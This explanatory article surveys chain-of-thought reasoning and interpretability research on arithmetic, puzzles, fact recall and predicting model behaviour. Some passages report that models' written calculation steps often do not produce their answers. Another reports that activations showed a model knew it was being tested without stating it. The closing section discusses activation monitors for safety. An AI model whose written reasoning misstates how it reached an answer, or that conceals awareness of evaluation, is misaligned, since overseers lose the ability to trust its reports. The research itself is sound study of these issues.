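The arithmetic circuits described earlier produce an answer in a single pass through the network. Many current models first write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words. Such a model can look up every step and still compute the answer by joining the steps together.

Take 347 × 285. A table of all products of two numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries. Long multiplication needs far fewer:

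1. For 347 × 5, 7 × 5 is 35, so write 5 and carry 3. Then 4 × 5 plus 3 is 23, so write 3 and carry 2. Finally, 3 × 5 plus 2 is 17. The result is 1,735.
2. In the same way, 347 × 8 is 2,776, which becomes 27,760 after a shift of one place.
3. 347 × 2 is 694, which becomes 69,400 after a shift of two places.
4. 1,735 + 27,760 is 29,495, and adding 69,400 gives 98,895.

The nine products of digits come from a 100-entry multiplication table, and the additions can use the 200-entry table for column addition. As with addition, these small lookups make up a procedure for numbers of any length.

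The text serves as working memory. Once the model has written 1,735, it can use attention to retrieve the number when it needs to add. Writing also lets layers earlier than the one that computed an intermediate result use it, because each written token enters the network again at the first layer. This would explain why models that fail to combine two facts when answering directly can often combine them in writing.

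### What written steps add to a fixed number of layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row for each token it writes. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) summarizes earlier theory about this limit for transformers whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. Without a chain of thought, these transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Writing out a chain of thought lets them solve any problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the input's length.

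Computer scientists expect that P contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so this theory doesn't show that a transformer needs written steps to multiply. The results also describe what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, and training may not find that setting.

Yu and colleagues prove that written steps don't help with some datasets. They count a dataset as memorized if the transformer gives the right answer to every item, whether it stores the answers or works them out. For some datasets of N items, the number of parameters needed to memorize them grows in proportion to N, ignoring smaller factors, with or without a chain of thought. One would expect this for a table of unrelated answers, which has no shared steps to write out.

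Yu and colleagues also prove that no transformer with parameters of fixed precision can evaluate modular arithmetic expressions of every length with what they call positive confidence, even with a chain of thought. For any chosen length, though, some such transformer can evaluate all expressions up to that length. This is consistent with the result about P, which lets precision grow with the input. One obstacle is that attention divides a fixed total among all the earlier tokens. If the attention scores are bounded, the largest share any one token can get shrinks as the text grows, which makes it harder to pick out the digit that matters.

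### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model could write out long multiplication and still get its final answer some other way, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 but added by a different method. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on products of two-digit numbers, prompting them to write two partial products and then their sum. The researchers changed one partial product by up to 9 and let the model continue. For 47 × 85, for example, the partial products are 235 and 3,760, and the answer is 3,995. If 235 becomes 238, a model that adds the written numbers should answer 3,998, while a model that ignores them should still answer 3,995.

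They labeled an answer "tracked" if the model exactly followed the change to at least one partial product, and "direct recall" otherwise. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the activations just before the sum, and used it to sort new problems. The table gives percentages. "Consistent" means that the written partial products add up to the written answer.

| Model | Tracked, consistent | Tracked, inconsistent | Not tracked, consistent | Not tracked, inconsistent | Right answers |
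|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 58.4 | 7.9 | 23.6 | 10.2 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.4 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 23.8 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 26.2 | 7.9 | 53.7 | 34.7 |

Nearly a quarter of Qwen's solutions look like sound calculations, but according to the probe, their answers don't depend on the written partial products. Someone who read only the text would wrongly conclude that the model got the answer by adding them.

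Answers that fail this test are not necessarily "direct recall". The model might compute the product in a single pass, with heuristics or circuits like those described earlier, or it might correct 238 to 235. A model that adds badly would also fail. More than half of Llama's solutions are both untracked and inconsistent, so poor addition may explain them better than recall does. Llama's many tracked but inconsistent solutions are odd, because a model that adds the altered numbers correctly should usually add the original ones correctly too. Some of these may be probe errors.

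Hong and colleagues then rewarded models for agreement between the text and the probe. In multiplication, this training shifted the models' internal calculation toward the steps they wrote. In two-step factual questions, it mostly changed what the models reported. Whether a written calculation affects the model's answer therefore depends partly on how developers train the model.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) had the open model OLMo 3 7B add numbers with two, four or six digits at each of three stages of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The stages were fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

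Reinforcement learning made the written reasoning more useful. When Dalton gave each version's reasoning to the other versions, all three answered more accurately with text from the final version than with text from the others, and which version read the text made little difference. Only the final version did significantly better with reasoning than without it. Its gain was 6.2 percentage points, which was not significantly larger than the first version's. Blocking attention to statements that used a carry also changed later predictions more in the second and third versions than in the first.

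Probes could read the carries from the network's activations about equally well before and after reinforcement learning, but Dalton could not reliably use this information to change the answer. The test resembled the one suggested earlier for the carry in 347 + 285. Pushing the activations in the directions found by the probes did not work, and ordinary activation patching never produced the predicted answer. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced it in 1 of 64 cases for the first version and 8 of 64 for the last.

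This failure doesn't prove that the model ignores carries. Dalton notes that the model may represent them in a distributed or nonlinear way, or that the interventions may have been in the wrong place. The model may instead hold a continuous estimate of the carry, as *The Shape of Addition* proposes, in which case there would be no yes-or-no value to swap. It can also reread the digits and carries it has written down, so changing one internal copy may have little effect.

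### The Illusion of Thinking dispute

If a model carries out an algorithm in writing, a larger version of the same problem should require more steps but no new ability. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on four puzzles with models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8.

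In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, around 8 disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalize.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. Models sometimes cut a long solution short on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With a three-person boat, there is no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study had counted such cases as failures. When Lawsen asked models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower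 of Hanoi, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The objection that some River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases. But the models had mostly failed from three pairs upward, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. Output limits explain less of the failure on Tower of Hanoi, because by Lawsen's own estimate 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks, and the models failed well before that. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

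The successful programs are also weaker evidence than they seem. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may have stored the whole program and looked it up, leaving the computation to the computer that runs it.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Tower of Hanoi, asking for only a few moves at a time removed the output-length problem, but the model still began to fail at about 8 disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably moved 100 pairs with a four-person boat but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the solution repeats the same two trips. The smaller puzzles require a search for the right sequence. The number of moves is therefore a poor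 guide to how difficult a puzzle will be for a model.

### Slips and hard steps

A sudden collapse doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the algorithm. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(solving n disks) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

With p = 0.99, a model would solve 73 percent of 5-disk puzzles, 28 percent of 7-disk puzzles, 8 percent of 8-disk puzzles and almost no 10-disk puzzles.

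In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again found abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50 percent. They take abrupt drops as a sign of brittle heuristics, because a model that followed an algorithm should get worse gradually. The formula above, which they also give, is a problem for this interpretation because it predicts a steep drop even for a model that follows the algorithm and occasionally slips.

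Independent errors on each move don't fit the original results well either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5-disk puzzles almost every time. If that means 97 percent, it got each move right about 99.9 percent of the time and should have solved 78 percent of 8-disk puzzles. It mostly failed on them, so single moves must become harder in larger puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when it always picked its top-scoring token, so random word choice was not the main cause of the failures.

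In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) located the errors more precisely using Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave the models the winning strategy and, in a fresh prompt for each step, asked for the next move and the resulting board. The models made almost no mistakes on most steps, but on a few steps they were wrong more than half the time. When they were wrong, they had usually chosen the right move but miscopied a long row of same-colored checkers. For example, o4-mini tended to leave one out.

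Taking a majority vote over many tries removes random slips but not a mistake made in most of them. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96 percent of puzzles with 16 checkers on each side, which take 288 moves, but none with 15 on each side, which take 255. A procedure with a few bad entries in its table would fail this way, because it would repeat the same mistake whenever it reached a particular state. The bad steps differed from model to model. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 predict eight steps at a time and combined predictions from neighboring starting points, it solved every puzzle with 15 on each side.

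Models can also now carry out much longer procedures. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps of a simple task and DeepSeek-R1 more than 100, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at four without a chain of thought. Still, GPT-5 got only 72 percent on the hard part of *BeyondBench* (2025), a collection of algorithmic problems. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than all the models in these tests, so their limits are probably higher. Utsho and colleagues' tests included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, so the collapse may have moved to larger puzzles without disappearing.

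### Reasoning as a way to find stored facts

Written reasoning can help even when a question requires only one fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it without any reasoning when given the original text preceding it. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to answer four questions about it, two in the original direction and two reversed, and get each one right more than half the time.

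GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11 to 12 percent. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 20 percent of the facts it had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model find a stored answer and only sometimes helps it derive or guess one.

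The strict test makes the gap look larger because a model has to pass all four questions, but the failures were not random. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most popular ones. It directly recalled 63 percent of the encoded rare facts and 85 percent of the encoded popular ones. A model can therefore score low on rare facts because it fails to retrieve answers it has stored.

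Reasoning could help a model answer reversed questions by replacing one difficult lookup with several easy ones. A model that can't say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk might list bands from Manchester and then check where each one first played. Writing each name lets the model look up the fact in the direction it learned. The study did not test this explanation directly, but reasoning shrank GPT-5's gap between original and reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

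On multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well on reversed questions as on the originals. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions and have trouble only with recalling it. But the options include the name "Oasis", so a model could choose correctly with only the forward association.

### New mathematical proofs

In 2026, AI proved mathematical statements that had long been open, including some famous ones. If nobody had found a proof before, the training data contained none, so the models could not have retrieved the whole answer and had to combine steps in a new way.

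The proofs don't show how the models found each step. A step may be a known lemma or standard technique that the model has stored, just as each line of 347 × 285 relies on entries in a small table. The proofs also don't show how reliably the models carry out each step. A system that tries thousands of approaches and checks each one needs only one to work, so a model could help prove a new theorem and still miscopy a row of checkers every time.

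## Predicting behavior from internal mechanisms

A correct answer, or even a new proof, is weak evidence of how a model will do on the next problem. Researchers who know which steps the model relies on can check whether it still performs them on an unfamiliar input. For the two hypothetical adding models described earlier, knowing the steps would be enough to predict how each would do on ten-digit sums. Researchers know only parts of the mechanisms in real language models, so they have had to test whether this partial knowledge improves predictions.

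### Checking for a familiar mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) developed two methods for predicting whether a model's answer is right. In one of their tasks, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right name is Mary. Earlier work found that models solve this task using an intermediate value that represents whether the right name comes first or second. In this example, it comes first.

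The researchers searched Llama 3 8B Instruct for a few directions in the residual stream that carry this position. The search swaps the part of the vector along those directions between two prompts:

r_new = r_base − QᵀQ r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of Q are the directions, and QᵀQ r is the part of r that lies along them. The search adjusts Q until the swaps change the model's answers as we would predict from the position.

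Counterfactual simulation then tests a new prompt, such as a translated or reworded one, in four steps:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the part of the vector that should hold the position. Suppose the position is "earlier name".
2. Take a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as "When Alice and Tom had lunch, Alice gave a fork to", where the answer is Tom, the later name.
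3. Insert the saved part. If it really holds "earlier name", the model should now answer "Alice".
4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts and average the results.

A high average means the model formed the position in the usual way, so the method predicts a right answer to the new prompt. If the average is low, the method predicts a wrong answer.

Value probing takes less work. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to distinguish "earlier name" from "later name" using only the directions in Q. They then use the classifier's confidence on a new prompt to predict whether the model will answer correctly. If the vector lies near the boundary between the two values, confidence is low and they predict an error.

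### Results on five tasks

Huang and colleagues measured success by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Besides the task with names, they used PriceTag, which asks whether an item's price falls between two bounds, and RAVEL, which tests recall of facts. The other two tasks were MMLU and UnlearnHP, a test of following an instruction. For comparison, they used the probability the model gave to its own answer, and ordinary linear probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows one changed version of each task, with the best-scoring variant of the confidence measure and of counterfactual simulation:

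| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| PriceTag, another currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| RAVEL, other worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| MMLU, added distractor | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| UnlearnHP, new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

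Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changed versions and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on the original prompts, and for PriceTag an ordinary probe did better there, scoring 0.955 compared with 0.907. The probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed, probably because it had learned signs of a right answer that were specific to the original prompts.

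The near-perfect score on names needs some caution, because the position used to predict the name in step 3 can come from either the model's answer or the new prompt. Taking it from the prompt amounts to using the right answer, which nobody would have for an unsolved question.

Huang and colleagues conclude that methods based on the mechanism work better for tasks with a clear procedure, while the model's own confidence works better for tasks that rely on memorization. Their results support the conclusion about procedures better than the one about memorization. On RAVEL, counterfactual simulation beat the model's confidence on the original prompts (0.924 to 0.836) and on both changed versions. The MMLU results fit their conclusion somewhat better, since confidence was ahead on the original prompts (0.810 to 0.785). MMLU questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share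 little except their multiple-choice form, so researchers know little about a common mechanism they could check.

Counterfactual simulation may have done well on RAVEL, which tests factual recall, because of how the researchers made the prompts unfamiliar. The model was right 90 percent of the time on the original prompts and 78 percent with other worked examples, so many of the new errors were probably failures to retrieve facts it had stored. The method can detect that kind of failure. It is probably worse at detecting wrong stored facts, because a model retrieves them through the same steps as right ones.

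Both methods require running the model on the new input, so they can flag a doubtful answer but can't forecast behavior on inputs nobody has tried. They also predict only whether an answer is wrong, not what the answer will be.

### Sums in digits and in words

Finding the position of a name requires a detailed hypothesis about the mechanism. A simpler approach is to find the components a model uses on a task it does well, then measure how much it uses the same components on a harder version. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They tested 13 language models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) on 2,000 additions and subtractions of two- and three-digit numbers. Each problem appeared in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

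To find the circuit, the researchers used attribution patching, a fast linear approximation to activation patching. They compared each problem with one in which plus and minus were swapped, and estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model's preference for its own answer to the original problem. Using the model's own answers let them find the neurons it used even when it was wrong. The 1 percent of neurons with the highest estimated contributions on problems written in digits made up the "numeric circuit".

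Overlap is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The last two columns of the table show what share of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's correctness across problems each measure accounted for.

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy | Circuit use | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – | – |
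| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 | 6.0% | 11.1% |

An overlap of 0.145 means the English and numeric circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. Models with more overlap tended to do better in English. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.92, and the correlation for Italian was not significant. Better models might also have more overlap for some other reason.

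Comparing problems within the same model avoids that difficulty. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the contributions of the neurons in the numeric circuit. In English, this total was significantly higher for correctly solved problems in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. Patching the activations directly gave a similar result, so the result did not depend on the linear approximation. Easier problems might still engage the circuit more and also be easier to solve by other means, and the statistical comparison with other predictors did not include the number of digits or terms.

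### Why failure is easier to predict

When a model barely used its numeric circuit on a problem written in words, its accuracy was close to zero. Accuracy was higher when it used the circuit heavily, but many answers were still wrong. This makes sense if the circuit is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. A model could convert "forty-four" into its usual representation of 44 and add with its usual neurons, but still get a carry wrong or write the result incorrectly.

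Huang and colleagues similarly found that some early representations strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

An unused circuit predicts failure only if the model has no other way to reach the answer. For example, a model that has stored the answer to "two plus two" could give it without using its addition circuit. Stored answers are unlikely to help much with two- and three-digit numbers written in Italian, so the test was well suited to showing the asymmetry. De Varda and colleagues caution that their method shows which neurons two formats share, not which procedure those neurons carry out.

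A measure that requires no knowledge of the mechanism predicted correctness at least as well. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ p(token) log p(token)

Entropy is low when the model strongly favors one token and high when it is undecided. In English, entropy and circuit use accounted for about the same amount of variation, but in Spanish and Italian entropy accounted for clearly more. Circuit use still added information in all three languages and matched or beat two trained probes. It also gives a clue about why a model is likely to fail, which entropy does not. For someone who only needs to decide which answers to distrust, entropy would be the simpler choice.

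### Probes that read the format of a question

A researcher might instead train a probe to detect whether a model is recalling or reasoning, and use it to predict how the model will do on a new question. But examples of recall and reasoning usually come from different datasets, which also differ in wording and layout.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*. They took 250 questions from each of three datasets, meant to test deduction, generalization from examples, and inference to the best explanation. A linear probe on Qwen3 14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. After the researchers removed the information linearly predictable from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to 33.5 percent, about chance.

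That drop does not prove that the probe had detected only format. Each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so removing dataset identity also removed the label the probe was supposed to predict. The researchers acknowledge that this may have discarded a real signal. Their experiment does show that the original 100 percent score could have come from recognizing the source of the questions rather than the kind of reasoning. A better test would use questions with the same layout and vocabulary, such as a memorized sum and an unfamiliar one containing the same numbers.

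A result that seems to separate recall from computation has a similar weakness. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would give inconsistent answers when sampled ten times. On average, the probes became informative after about 7 percent of the layers for factual questions and 28 percent for mathematical ones. This could suggest that models look up facts early and compute later.

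However, a simple classifier given only the words of the question matched or beat the early probe in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual dataset. This may be because some topics produce less consistent answers, and the classifier can identify the topic from the words. On grade-school word problems, the probes beat the word classifier in the four models, out of five, whose probes passed the researchers' validity checks. Agreement among the sampled answers separated right from wrong answers better than either the probe or the model's stated confidence, but measuring it requires generating several answers to each question.

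### Copied, mixed or computed

Even a probe for a specific intermediate value can mislead. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) distinguishes three situations in which a probe might read the sum a + b from a model's activations. The activations may contain copies of a and b, from which the probe can derive something about the sum. They may contain a general mixture of the two numbers, from which a probe could read a − b just as well. Or the model may have computed a + b in particular.

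Shalev Merin tests these possibilities by changing only part of a problem. A probe for the sum has to do better than one that receives separate codes for a and b. When the problem changes from addition to subtraction, the activations should encode the difference more strongly than the sum. Finally, if the model uses the sum, replacing the sum's component with one from another problem should change the answer, even though the copies of the inputs stay the same.

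A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent. Standard probes at the end of the prompt could identify a digit copied from a word problem only 12 to 27 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When Shalev Merin compared versions of a question that differed only in that digit, a probe could identify it 79 to 88 percent of the time on average in three models. The digit had been present, but differences between the questions had hidden it from the standard probes.

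In another experiment, Qwen2.5 7B had to name the capital of the country where a given city lies, without writing the country. From layer 12 onward, a simple classifier, or probe, could read the country from the last token of the prompt 92 to 100 percent of the time. Through layer 20, replacing the entire vector there did not change the answer. At the last token of the city's name, replacing only the country's component with another country's made the model name that other country's capital in 79 percent of cases. The model used the country at the city's name but only carried information about it at the end of the prompt, a difference that probing could not reveal.

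These tests have weaknesses. An early version of the addition-to-subtraction test missed a value that the model had certainly computed. The corrected version worked on new examples, but in small transformers it also gave a positive result wherever the value was present, even if the network didn't use it. For two-step sums of single digits, Qwen2.5 7B seemed to combine the numbers only in its late layers. Shalev Merin notes that this would also fit a memorized table with an entry for each combination of the three digits, so this approach did not settle whether the model looked up the answers.

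### Circuits that depend on the prompts

Predictions from a circuit also assume that the model uses the same circuit on other inputs. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of four tasks, such as addition and recalling which object is in which box, and found a circuit for each version. They then tested whether each circuit could reproduce the model's behavior on another version of the same task.

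Of 136 pairs of versions across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In the task with boxes, Qwen2.5 7B's circuit for questions about the first object mentioned had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Addition was more stable, with three of its five pairs transferring both ways and the other two one way.

A circuit with high faithfulness can also contain a mixture of mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found from equal numbers of addition and box problems scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found from only one of the tasks scored close to zero or below on the other. Most of the combined circuit's connections were also in one or both of the single-task circuits, so it seems to have contained both mechanisms side by side.

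A circuit that combines several mechanisms could be a poor basis for prediction, because it would not show which one a new prompt will use. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which components matter for them, then looking for a circuit in each group. They treat these groups as hypotheses, since two prompts can have similar patterns of component importance without relying on the same procedure.

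### Proving a minimum accuracy

All of these predictions are based on a sample of inputs. The strongest alternative is a mathematical proof of a model's minimum accuracy across all inputs in a defined range. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derived such proofs from known mechanisms.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. The task has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to check them all. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

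The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets far more weight than 31. The margin is smallest for inputs such as 50, 49, 49, 49, where 50 gets only about 53 percent of the attention.

A shorter proof relies on the network being made up of separate paths whose effects add up. For the input 12, 50, 7, 31, the proof only has to check sequences that contain only 50, 31 and one of the other two numbers, such as 12, 50, 12, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs also use the way attention increases with a number's size, so they don't have to check every combination of three numbers.

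| Method of proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guaranteed accuracy falls, even though the network's actual accuracy stays the same, because the proof must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. When the description of the attention pattern matched a network more closely, proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations, because a vague or inaccurate explanation will produce a weak guarantee or a long proof.

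A proof about a network's behavior can be shorter if the network computes its answers than if it looks them up. A proof that checks every input treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion separate numbers. The other two proofs leave only about 16,000 and 8,000 numbers unexplained, because many inputs share the same steps. If the network had stored an independent answer for every input, a proof would have to check each one.

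### Why the proofs do not scale

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation always leaves out small effects that look like noise. If 100 of these errors each have size 1 and a random sign, their total is typically about 10 in size. But a proof must allow for a total of 100 if it can't rule out that they all have the same sign. In a network with several layers, errors can also multiply as they pass from one matrix to the next.

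This happened even in the one-layer networks. The combined matrix that determines attention was very close to a single simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next one. But when the researchers approximated each of its component matrices separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Multiplying the matrices together avoids this but takes more computation. Language models have many layers, including MLP layers, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why their small errors don't build up.

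A proof also needs exact definitions of a correct answer and of the range of inputs. These are easy to give when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but not when it is giving helpful advice or writing harmless code.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded this work, is now pursuing estimates without a guarantee. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by ARC researcher Winer (2026), describes the approach, which aims to calculate from a network's weights how often it will behave in some way, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Many of the methods break the calculation into terms that have no apparent reason to be correlated. In the example with 100 errors, this would justify an estimate near 10 instead of 100, but the estimate could be wrong if the errors are related.

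If predicting behavior from internal mechanisms worked on a language model, it could estimate the rate of a very rare failure before anyone had seen one, which sampling can't do. The best result so far is for MLP networks with random weights, where an algorithm estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain learned structure that the estimate must account for. Another unsolved problem Winer lists is handling realistic inputs, which researchers can usually define only through examples.

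### From complete explanations to practical tools

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

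Part of the reason is that Anthropic's models have been involved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on outside systems, and the company needs to find out what led to them. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's text may reveal less about what it is doing. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations directly.

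*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the more practical tools. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the vector from that description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, even though it had not written this.

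The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. Like a probe's output, a description may also contain information that the model doesn't use.

The change in priorities is not evidence that knowing a mechanism fails to improve predictions. Counterfactual simulation needed only one or two intermediate values, not a complete account of Llama 3. But a monitor that reads activations can detect a rare failure only once the input that causes it arrives. Predicting that failure in advance would require methods closer to the proofs or to Winer's estimates, which so far work only on networks far smaller or simpler than today's language models.
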